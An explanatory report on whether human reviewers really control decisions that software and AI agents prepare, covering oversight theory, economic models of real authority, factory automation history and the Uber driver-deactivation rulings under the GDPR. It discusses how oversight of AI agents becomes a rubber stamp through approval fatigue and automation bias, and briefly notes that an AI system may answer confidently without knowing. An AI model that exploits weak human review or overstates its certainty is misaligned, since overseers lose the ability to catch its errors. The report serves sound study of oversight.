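# Keeping humans in real control of decisions as AI takes over cognitive work

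## What does it mean for a person to control a decision?

Engineers, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers all study human control over automated decisions, in which software does some or all of the cognitive work and a person keeps some part in the decision. Examples include algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers, fully or in part) and clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians warnings, diagnoses or treatment suggestions about a patient). Others are found in financial trading and in programming, where AI agents write and run code but need a developer's permission for some steps. In many of these settings someone still has the right to say no, which may or may not amount to control.

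An invented case helps to separate the two. Dana works in the claims department of an insurance company. Software compares each claim with the policy and proposes to pay or refuse it. No proposal takes effect until Dana clicks "approve" or "reject". She handles 200 claims a day, so she has about two minutes for each. Her screen shows a short summary, and the invoices and photographs are two menus away. When she rejects a proposal, she has to write a paragraph explaining why. By Friday she has gone through 1,000 claims and approved 970 of the proposals.

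Dana is a *reviewer*: the process requires her sign-off, or at least lets her overturn the machine's decision. *Sign-off* is a person's approval of a machine's proposal before it takes effect. On paper she also has *decision authority*, the power to settle what happens in a case and not only to advise on it or record it. But that power can be of two kinds. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide, which comes from law, a contract or a job title. *Real authority* is effective power over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. (The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction for firms.)

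Dana has formal authority, but we can't tell from the description whether she has real authority. Her employer's log would look the same whether she opened the invoices when a summary looked odd and rejected exactly the 30 claims the software got wrong, or clicked through the pile and rejected one now and then for appearances.

### In the loop and on the loop

Dana's position is usually called *human in the loop*, which means that no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. In a *human on the loop* arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Dana would be on the loop if the insurer paid claims automatically and she sat at a dashboard with a button for stopping payments.

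*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines being in the loop and on the loop by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process produces no decision without her contribution, and on the loop if it produces decisions by default but she can prevent or change them. If a claims reviewer is off sick, for example, claims pile up if she is in the loop and go out without her if she is on it. Older scales of automation treat this difference as one more increment. On one of them, a single step separates a computer that carries out its suggestion if the human approves from one that gives the human a limited time to object.

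A person's role can differ from one function of a machine to another. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct it live, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some influence over it.

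A person can be a gate in a process without overseeing it. Claims can't be paid without Dana's click, but that doesn't show that the process depends on her judgement. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone with systematic preparation for the role, who can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A reviewer who approves everything without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. A well-prepared person on the loop may protect claimants better, which matters for legal standards that require only a human somewhere in the process. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, likewise argue that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

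Baum and Laux go further and define oversight as an on-the-loop role, because the overseer has to stand outside the process. That is stricter than ordinary usage, but it reflects a practical worry. Someone who has to keep the claims moving is part of the process. Checking the process is a different job, and the two jobs can conflict even when one person does both.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

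*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four necessary conditions that Dana would have to meet for her sign-off to be more than a click. The paper starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and works out what a person needs in order to do that.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does a reviewer whose organisation ignores objections by default. Dana would lack it if the proposals she rejected went back into the queue and the insurer paid them the next day anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options. An unattractive option, such as stopping a whole production line when that is expensive, still counts as real because it works.

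*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The knowledge need not be perfect. Suppose a flood happened the day before a customer's policy began, and the summary on Dana's screen leaves out the date. She can reject the proposal, but she can't tell from the summary that she should.

*Self-control* means that a person can choose any of the options open to them and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. On this account, a person can lack self-control without anything being wrong with them.

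*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to do what the role is for. In the paper's bluntest example, a racist supervises a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour. He has the power, the knowledge and the self-control, but he uses them to do harm. In a milder case, a reviewer who must justify each override in writing may let a wrong proposal stand because she doubts her explanation will hold up. Dana's compulsory paragraph gives her that motive many times a day.

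Sterz and colleagues note that power, knowledge and self-control together are also the standard conditions of moral responsibility. They describe an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, if Dana could not have known about the flood date, she is not morally responsible for the payment, even though her name is on it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

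All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues leave that threshold open, so a designer can use their account to decide what to check, but not to determine whether a system meets each condition well enough.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) examine control across the whole system, including its people and rules. A checklist for one person at one desk would leave out the developers who built the software and the managers who set the quota. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans must keep "meaningful control" but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in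 which a person controls an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They turn each of these two requirements into a necessary condition for controlling a machine.

The condition they call *tracking* is that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. If those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. One image classifier successfully separated wolves from huskies by detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A claims system could have the same defect if it refused fraudulent claims because past fraudsters happened to use a certain phone app. It would then refuse the next honest customer who used that app. If Dana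 reliably noticed those customers, Dana and the software together would track the right reasons, even though the software alone would not.

The reasons can belong to designers, lawmakers or others along the chain rather than the operator. So a system could in principle be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves its individual outputs. It also follows that a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on does not put a system under control.

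*Tracing* is the condition that an outcome can be followed back to a person who properly understood it. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the insurer's developers know that the software misreads handwritten invoices, but assume that reviewers will deal with it. Dana accepts that she is accountable for mistakes, but believes that the software reads everything correctly. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the outcome can't be traced to anyone, and giving Dana the title of "responsible person" would not change that.

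Tracing can also lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of control when he crashes and still be responsible, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. By the same reasoning, a manager who sets a quota of 200 claims a day, knowing that it impairs a reviewer's attention, may be responsible for errors that the reviewer was unable to catch.

Control in this sense does not guarantee good decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack meets both conditions for control. An insurer that builds software to refuse valid claims is also in control.

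The framework also does little to address cases in which the relevant reasons, weighed against each other, do not favour any single option, as Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. For example, the insurer might run a hardship fund with money left for only one family, when one applicant has lost more and the other has less to fall back on. Software will still rank one of them first. It may have taken account of every relevant reason, but those reasons do not determine the ranking. Somebody ought to make that choice knowingly, and a ranking that looks like a calculation hides the fact that there was a choice to make.

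AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, make tracking harder still. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved each message, she would gain nothing from having the agent, but if she reviewed only overall patterns, she might miss a breach of confidence. They distinguish reasons close to an action (send this draft) from distant ones (keep unpublished work confidential), and note that a system can respond perfectly to the close ones while failing to respond to the distant ones. They propose that she write down the distant reasons in advance, along with the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, and revise these rules after inspecting what happened. The proposal is philosophical, and how well people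 write such rules is an empirical question.

### What an approval rate leaves out

An organisation cannot read any of these conditions off a log. It can count approvals and rejections, and three rates matter here:

- The *catch rate* is the share of the machine's wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects.
- The *false rejection rate* is the share of the machine's right proposals that the reviewer rejects.
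- The *approval rate* is the share of all proposals, right or wrong, that the reviewer approves.

Only the approval rate comes straight from the log. For the other two, someone has to establish independently which proposals were wrong.

Suppose that 30 of Dana's 1,000 proposals were wrong. Here are three reviewers who would each have approved 97% of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals rejected (of 30) | Right proposals rejected (of 970) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate |
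|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Catches half the errors | 15 | 15 | 50% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | about 1 | about 29 | 3% | 3% | 97% |

The random reviewer catches an average of 0.9 errors a week, and in about two weeks out of five she catches none. About 29 of the 970 proposals she approves are wrong. That is 3%, the same error rate as with no review. She also holds up 29 sound decisions.

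The algebra is short. If *w* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, then

approval rate = 1 − *wc* − (1 − *w*)*f*.

The log gives only the approval rate, which isn't enough to solve an equation with three unknowns. Even if the insurer knows that *w* is 3%, an approval rate of 97% is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%.

The approval rate does, however, limit the share of errors the reviewer can have caught. She can't have caught more errors than the number of proposals she rejected, so her catch rate is at most (1 − approval rate) / *w*. If 10% of the proposals were wrong and Dana approved 97%, she caught at most 30% of the errors. A high approval rate can therefore show that a review is failing when the machine is known to err often, but it can never show that a review works.

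Real systems do produce figures like Dana's. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, most of which probably concern safe, routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make such decisions, cautions against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may equally come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

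The catch rate is also limited because it counts every error equally, whether it is a small overpayment or a wrongly refused operation. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which is closer to what a claimant cares about but much harder to measure.

Two common terms describe ways a reviewer's checking goes wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, Dana approves a proposal even though the invoice she has open shows a conflicting date. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many proposals in a row. For example, Dana no longer opens the invoice by the 180th claim of the day.

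## Does automating thought shift authority in a way that automating physical labour did not?

Automating thought arguably shifts authority in a way that automating physical labour did not, because it leaves people less to decide. A crane operator chooses which load to lift and where to put it, and the crane supplies the force. A loom repeats a pattern that somebody has designed. By the time Dana reads "refuse" on her screen, her claims software has selected the facts, weighed them and produced an answer, which she can only accept or reject. Software that produces a diagnosis, a ranking of job applicants or a plan has likewise already made most of the choice.

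Economists used to rely on a similar contrast between physical and mental work when they predicted how machines would affect jobs. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) recounts that mental tasks seemed essential to work and out of reach for machines, so economists expected more machinery to make workers more productive. Computers weakened this contrast by taking over some mental tasks. Spreadsheets, for example, took over the bookkeeper's recalculations, but they also made accountants and analysts far more productive.

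The history of the factory also casts doubt on the contrast between automating physical labour and automating thought, because it suggests that many workers lost control over decisions when machines took over the physical effort.

### Who decided on the factory floor

*Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) examines the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". A machinist in Taylor's day received a drawing of a part and decided nearly everything else. Taylor counted twelve variables in the use of a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the speed. Over 26 years from 1880, he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on those results, regardless of their own experience.

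Taylor wanted "all possible brain work" moved from the shop to a planning department, and he could do that with the machines he had, without automating them. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution. He prefers that phrase to "mental and manual labour" because managers went on to divide mental work the same way, with a few people planning and many carrying out fragments of the plan. A claims office in which Dana applies rules somebody else wrote would fit his description even without the software.

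In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble (1979) studied two ways engineers could automate the same work. After the Second World War, General Electric and a few smaller firms developed *record-playback*, which copied a machinist's skill. The machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the motions on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape reproduced them. The alternative, *numerical control*, bypassed that skill by having programmers turn the drawing of a part into a mathematical path for the cutting tool and then into coded instructions.

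Record-playback found few buyers. One person who saw a demonstration asked for something "that will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control moved decisions about speeds, cuts and output from the machinist to management. Noble does not claim this was the only reason record-playback sold poorly. The air force wanted complex parts that record-playback could not produce, and the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959.

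Managers gained less control than they had intended. Tools wore down, castings were rough and programs contained errors, so operators had to keep intervening to produce usable parts. Operators also used the cutting-rate dials to slow the work, often to 70% or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials, and then had trouble producing finished parts. Noble criticises Braverman for inferring what happened on the shop floor from what managers intended.

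The same technology could also support quite different arrangements. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, operators were not allowed to edit the programs on their computer-controlled machines. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators with the same types of machine routinely edited programs, and the programmer in effect became their reviewer, approving the corrected version before it went into the library. Noble credits a powerful union and favourable laws, among other things, and says the arrangement was unusual even for Norway.

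Not everyone accepted Noble's picture of the American industry. He expanded the essay into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011), which prompted an exchange between Kuttner and Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, wrote that the big aerospace plants held fewer than 10% of the installed machines and that numerical control made workers in small job shops more skilled. Fallows admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. Noble's preface is less fatalistic, describing technology as a range of possibilities from which people choose.

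Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) reports on years of research in factories and offices. She observed that information technology can automate a task, as older machinery did, but can also "informate" it, turning the work into information that people can see and share. Her website presents this second capacity as unique to information technology. A paper-mill operator with good data might therefore gain authority. According to Kirkus Reviews, Zuboff found that workers either became automatons or took over decisions that supervisors used to make.

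Many managers disliked the second outcome. Talking About Organizations' *Informating at Work* summarises her finding that shared information threatened managers' sense of power, and that they turned the systems into tools for watching employees. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* describes a vicious circle in the book, in which managers limit workers' discretion, workers withdraw because they feel they have none, and managers then limit it further.

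### What survives of the contrast

Automating physical labour did shift authority, but it differs from automating thought in where the decisions went. Taylor, with little more than a slide rule and a planning office, moved decisions to planners, and numerical control later moved them to programmers and managers. These people either had the formal right to decide or worked for someone who did, so the office held both formal and real authority. A machinist who objected to a rate knew who was responsible for it and could strike over it.

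When software produces the diagnosis or the plan, the people in the office may lose the knowledge as well. A manager or doctor keeps the formal right to decide but depends on a system that has no such right and may be unable to explain its answer. People who used to gain from automation are then in the machinist's position, and if this happened widely enough, people in general could lose influence over how society runs.

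But much of the old pattern remains. If Dana's employer tunes the software to refuse more claims, real authority moves from Dana to her employer, much as it moved from machinists to managers. The case is new only to the extent that nobody at the insurer could have reached or explained the decision without the software.

Noble's operators also had protection that Dana lacks. They could often see at once when a cut went wrong, and managers needed somebody at the machine who could fix it. A wrongly refused claim looks the same on Dana's screen as a rightly refused one. As the software becomes more reliable, it becomes less obvious that the insurer needs her knowledge.

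### A model of the well-informed adviser

Aghion and Tirole's (1997) model of bosses and subordinates, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, can be used to work out how a better adviser affects the person who has the final say. In the model, a *principal* holds formal authority and can always overrule her *adviser* (the paper calls him the agent). Several options look identical at first, and at least one is so bad that a person who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick blindly.

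The principal studies the options and, with probability *E*, which depends on her effort, learns what they are worth. If she knows their worth, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. The adviser learns their worth with probability *e*. If he knows and she does not, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because it is likely to be better for her than nothing. On average it is worth *aB* to her, where *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. If neither knows, nothing happens.

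Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB* − the cost of her effort.

Suppose that the cost is *cE*²/2, so that each further bit of certainty costs more than the last. Raising *E* slightly gains her *B* in the extra cases where she learns the answer, but she gives up the *eaB* that she could have expected from the adviser anyway. The net gain is *B*(1 − *ae*) and the extra cost is *cE*. She does best where the two are equal:

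*E* = *B*(1 − *ae*)/*c*.

So she studies less when the adviser knows more, and also when she has more reason to trust him. Here is what happens as the adviser improves, with *B* = *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.9.

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal knows the answer (*E*) | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Chance that the adviser's choice stands because she does not know, (1 − *E*)*e* | about 23% | about 81% |
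| Her expected payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the adviser has real authority in 81% of cases, although the principal has kept all her original formal rights. She is better off than before, and she has not been lazy or gullible, because spending her own time on a decision gained her less once the adviser was usually right.

Aghion and Tirole also describe a special case in which the adviser's favourite is either the principal's favourite too, with probability *a*, or worth nothing to her. With *a* = 0.9, one proposal in ten is wrong, and she rejects a wrong one only if she has learned the answer herself. Her catch rate is therefore *E*, which falls from 55% to 14.5%. Her approval rate rises only from 94.5% to about 98.6%, so the change would barely show in her employer's log.

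Workload has a similar effect. If checking becomes twice as hard (*c* = 2) while the adviser stays at *e* = 0.5, *E* drops from 0.55 to 0.275. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and Dana faces both.

The model fits an AI adviser imperfectly. In the original, the adviser works harder when the principal interferes less, so *e* responds to *E*. The calculation above holds *e* fixed, which is reasonable for software that is already finished. But the model's adviser admits it when he knows nothing, whereas an AI system may give a confident answer anyway. The principal also knows *a*, how well the adviser's choices serve her interests, from the start. A person who relies on an AI system may have to find this out, and she can't learn much if she has stopped checking.

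*B* also includes only the principal's own payoff, so if a wrong refusal does Dana little harm, she will check less than the claimant would want, even if she manages her time perfectly. The model keeps *c* constant, but people who stop practising a skill tend to lose it, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned. Checking would then become harder, which would raise *c* and reduce *E* further.

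### When a less accurate machine is preferable

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to AI. The principal is now an organisation, and an AI system does its learning, so *E* is the chance that the AI identifies the best option. The human is an employee, such as a truck driver or a hiring manager, who decides how much effort to make. The organisation has to choose whether the AI or the employee gets the final say.

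If the AI has the final say, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI has no answer. A better AI gives her less reason to learn anything, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel". If she has the final say, her effort is useful whenever she finds something out, so she makes at least as much effort as before, and usually more. The formal right to decide can therefore influence real authority, because it gives a person a reason to become informed.

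A simple version of their model shows how a better AI can make the organisation worse off. Suppose that the AI has the final say and finds the answer with probability *E*, and that the employee's chance of finding it is 1 − *E*. The organisation's payoff is then *EB* + (1 − *E*)²*aB*. With *B* = 1 and *a* = 0.9, the payoff is 0.9 without AI. With an AI that finds the answer 44% of the time, it drops to about 0.72, because the AI doesn't fully make up for the employee's reduced effort. The payoff doesn't return to 0.9 until the AI finds the answer about 89% of the time. The example overstates the employee's ability, since the employee always finds the answer when there is no AI, so the exact thresholds matter less than the drop in payoff between them.

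An organisation stuck in that dip might prefer a less accurate system to the best one available. Athey and colleagues call such a system *unreliable AI*. Using one makes sense when the AI should have the final say but human effort still matters and responds strongly to the AI's quality. For cases where the human should have the final say, they describe *antagonistic AI*, which is biased towards choices the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them.

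Neither option helps when the AI is close to perfect, since the organisation can then let it decide. They also don't help when people's effort hardly changes with the AI's quality, because a better AI then leads to better decisions. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how strongly real employees respond. Patients or claimants would also have good reason to object if an organisation made its software worse to keep staff attentive. Giving the employee the final say uses the same incentive less perversely, but it works only if she gains something from being right.

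### Does cheap prediction make human judgement more valuable?

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give a more optimistic account of what is left for people. They divide a decision into *prediction*, which means using known information to produce new information, and *judgement*, which means working out how much each action would be worth in each situation. Their example in *Prediction Machines* (2018) is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of rain is little help to someone who doesn't know how much she likes staying dry or hates carrying an umbrella. They argue that judgement becomes more valuable as AI takes over prediction, and that only humans can supply it.

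Radiology shows how the division might work. Software might report that a liver mass has a 66.6% chance of being benign and a 33.3% chance of being malignant. Whether to operate still depends on how bad an unnecessary procedure would be compared with a missed cancer. Agrawal and colleagues add that the radiologist may not be the best person to make that judgement. Judgement could become more valuable while the authority to exercise it moves from the radiologist to another doctor.

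Their formal model supports the general idea. Suppose a safe action is worth 5 and a risky one is worth either 10 or 0. There are two equally likely situations, and in each there is a 40% chance that the risky action is worth 10. A person who can predict the situation but can't judge what the risky action is worth in it takes the safe 5, since the risky action averages only 4. If she can judge without effort but can't predict, she averages 5.8. With both abilities she averages 7, so prediction adds 1.2 when she can also judge and nothing when she can't.

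Prediction and judgement complement each other when judging is neither very slow nor very quick. Judgement takes time, and a good prediction saves a person from thinking about situations that won't arise. If judging is very slow, she may not bother with a prediction at all. If it is very quick, she would have thought through every situation anyway, so further improvement in her judgement makes prediction less valuable to her. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb add in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have made those decisions better.

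The larger difficulty is that Agrawal and colleagues treated recent AI as prediction technology and assumed that only humans could judge. This was easier to assume in 2019 than it is now, because AI agents plan and choose between actions, which requires some ranking of outcomes. An agent that handles messages for the head of a research group, for example, has to decide whether a late reply is better or worse than a clumsy one. It may get that ranking from its training, her instructions or her past choices. Estimating what she would prefer is itself a prediction problem, so advances in prediction can reduce the need for her judgement too.

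The optimistic view holds now only if people know something about the value of outcomes that AI systems cannot infer well, or have a right to decide regardless of what the systems infer. The second condition may last longer. Software might accurately predict which family Dana would choose for the last payment from the hardship fund, but the insurer could still have good reasons to want a person to choose.

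The system would also have to present its predictions separately from its choice. If Dana's screen showed a 70% chance of fraud, she could consider how much harm a refusal would do to an honest customer. If it showed only "refuse", somebody would already have made that judgement, perhaps a developer setting a threshold. Dana would need to see that judgement and have the time and authority to change it before the decision took effect.

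## Who decides when software manages workers?

Taylor's planning office needed clerks and slide rules to tell a machinist what to do next. Software can now do this for a whole workforce and take over much of the supervisor's job, from drawing up the rota to choosing who gets a warning. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) shows how common such tools have become. For this report, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States whether their firms had software for any of 15 management tasks.

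Four of the tasks involve instructing workers, such as allocating schedules or assigning clients. Seven involve monitoring, from recording working time to tracking people's location, fatigue and tone on phone calls. The remaining four are forms of evaluation: setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the US managers reported ten or more. European firms were about twice as likely to use software to instruct workers (69%) or monitor them (67%) as to evaluate them (35%). Across all six countries, only 14% of firms used it to penalize poor performance, while 23% used it to reward good performance.

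These percentages count firms that have a tool, not decisions that a tool makes. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes software that only collects data about workers. A firm counts as an adopter whether its software logs working hours or picks out people to discipline.

Among managers who used the tools, 60% said their own decisions had improved, and they credited better information, faster decisions and more autonomy. Nearly two-thirds also had at least one concern. The most common, which 28% raised, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic.

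The survey records managers' perceptions. It doesn't compare their decisions with an independent standard or establish who made them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can be better off with a good adviser while deciding less herself, so managers who had lost real authority could still truthfully report better decisions. They would be less likely to report more autonomy, so reports of more autonomy are at least some evidence that managers kept their authority or gained some. Learning more requires following a single decision from the software's first signal to its effect on a worker, which a lawsuit by Uber drivers made possible.

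### How Uber closed drivers' accounts

Uber sent each of the four drivers in the case a message saying it had deactivated their account for fraud. The decision was final, and three of the messages did not say what the driver was supposed to have done. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, with the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union, because they had lost their income from the platform and wanted to know how Uber had reached its conclusion.

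Two summaries of the later appeal, the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* and WageIndicator's *April 2023*, give Uber's account of the process. Software known as ERAF checked for fraud using dozens of rules and sent a signal to a risk team based in Kraków, Poland, when it found a possible case. Under internal protocols, the team also had to look at other facts and circumstances and use them to confirm or rule out fraud. Two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

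On paper, then, this was a human-in-the-loop arrangement with two reviewers. That mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Article 22 in principle prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. There are exceptions, for example if the person has consented or the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must still offer safeguards, including the right to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

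A company can avoid all of this if its decision is not *solely* automated, which gives it a strong reason to put a person in the process. European regulators anticipated this, and their guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a symbolic reviewer does not count, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Under another passage of the guidelines, quoted in lecture slides on the Dutch law site Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account. Uber's protocol fits that description well, but it was unclear whether anyone in Kraków followed it.

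### Two judgments in 2021 that did not test the review

In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's staff had intervened meaningfully and refused the drivers' request for information about the algorithm. Under Dutch civil procedure, a court treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. Gellert and colleagues point out that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its risk team, so the court accepted the two-person investigation as fact without examining how it worked.

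In a separate case the same year, the District Court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers within a week. It was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant puts up no defence. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court concluded that it could regard those dismissals as solely automated.

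Within a few months, the same court treated Uber's deactivations as meaningfully reviewed in one judgment and as fully automated in another. Each time, the losing side had failed to dispute the relevant facts, so neither judgment helps much in establishing what the reviewers did.

### What the Court of Appeal found missing

The four drivers appealed, and this time Uber's review was in dispute. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's decisions about three of them were solely automated, although Uber had said staff investigated every case by hand. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, the London barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the drivers' side.

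Uber had not explained how the employees' judgement influenced the outcome, as the court would have expected. Nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to tell their side. The court would also have expected examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent, but it had none.

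The fourth driver lost. Uber said that an employee had interviewed him before the deactivation, and he did not dispute this, so the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

These findings come close to two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. An interview can improve reviewers' epistemic access by giving them facts the software never had, such as a road closure that explains a suspicious detour. Cases in which a conversation changed the result would be evidence of causal power, though the court did not ask for a catch rate.

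Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would catch half of the software's false alarms. If both have to agree, one objection is enough, so the pair would catch 75% of false alarms if their mistakes were independent. But if they look at the same signal on the same screen and miss the same things, the second reviewer adds nothing and the catch rate stays at 50%. If neither has anything to go on except the signal, the catch rate could be close to zero.

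The judgment is also limited as evidence, because it establishes only that Uber failed to show a real review, not that its staff clicked through the cases without reading them. An interview is an imperfect test too, since the interviewer may have already made up their mind. Still, Uber was in the best position to say what its own risk team did, and it gave the court little beyond a description of the procedure.

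### A better review can mean less explanation

The ruling required Uber to explain itself to the three successful drivers. Metikoš reports that the court wanted information about the factors behind the decision and their respective weight at an aggregate level. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection, but the court found that these concerns could not justify withholding everything. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply.

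The fourth driver had no such right. The court read Article 15 narrowly, as requiring an explanation of an algorithm's logic only when the decision falls under Article 22. A worker whose case a person really reviews can therefore lose the right to learn how the software reached its suggestion. Under this reading, a claimant has a weaker case for an explanation if Dana carefully checks the refusal than if she approves it without looking.

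Metikoš criticises this result, since an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. The narrow reading has some support in the text, and Metikoš concedes that it is understandable given the provision's unclear wording. The EU has since adopted the Platform Work Directive, which specifically covers people who work through apps like Uber's.

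### A fine for having no reviewer at all

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later examined decisions that Uber's software made without human involvement. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the authority had fined the company €825 million in a decision dated 17 August 2026. It would be the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR.

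The case began when a French human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to France's data protection authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers, contrary to Article 22, and had not told them enough about those decisions, contrary to Article 13.

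The first violation covers two kinds of deactivation. The software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and it made the block permanent if ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority's statement, quoted in Paganini's *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026), says "There was no human assessment here," and the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

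Uber disputes part of this and has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to challenge a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and none became permanent without a human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud.

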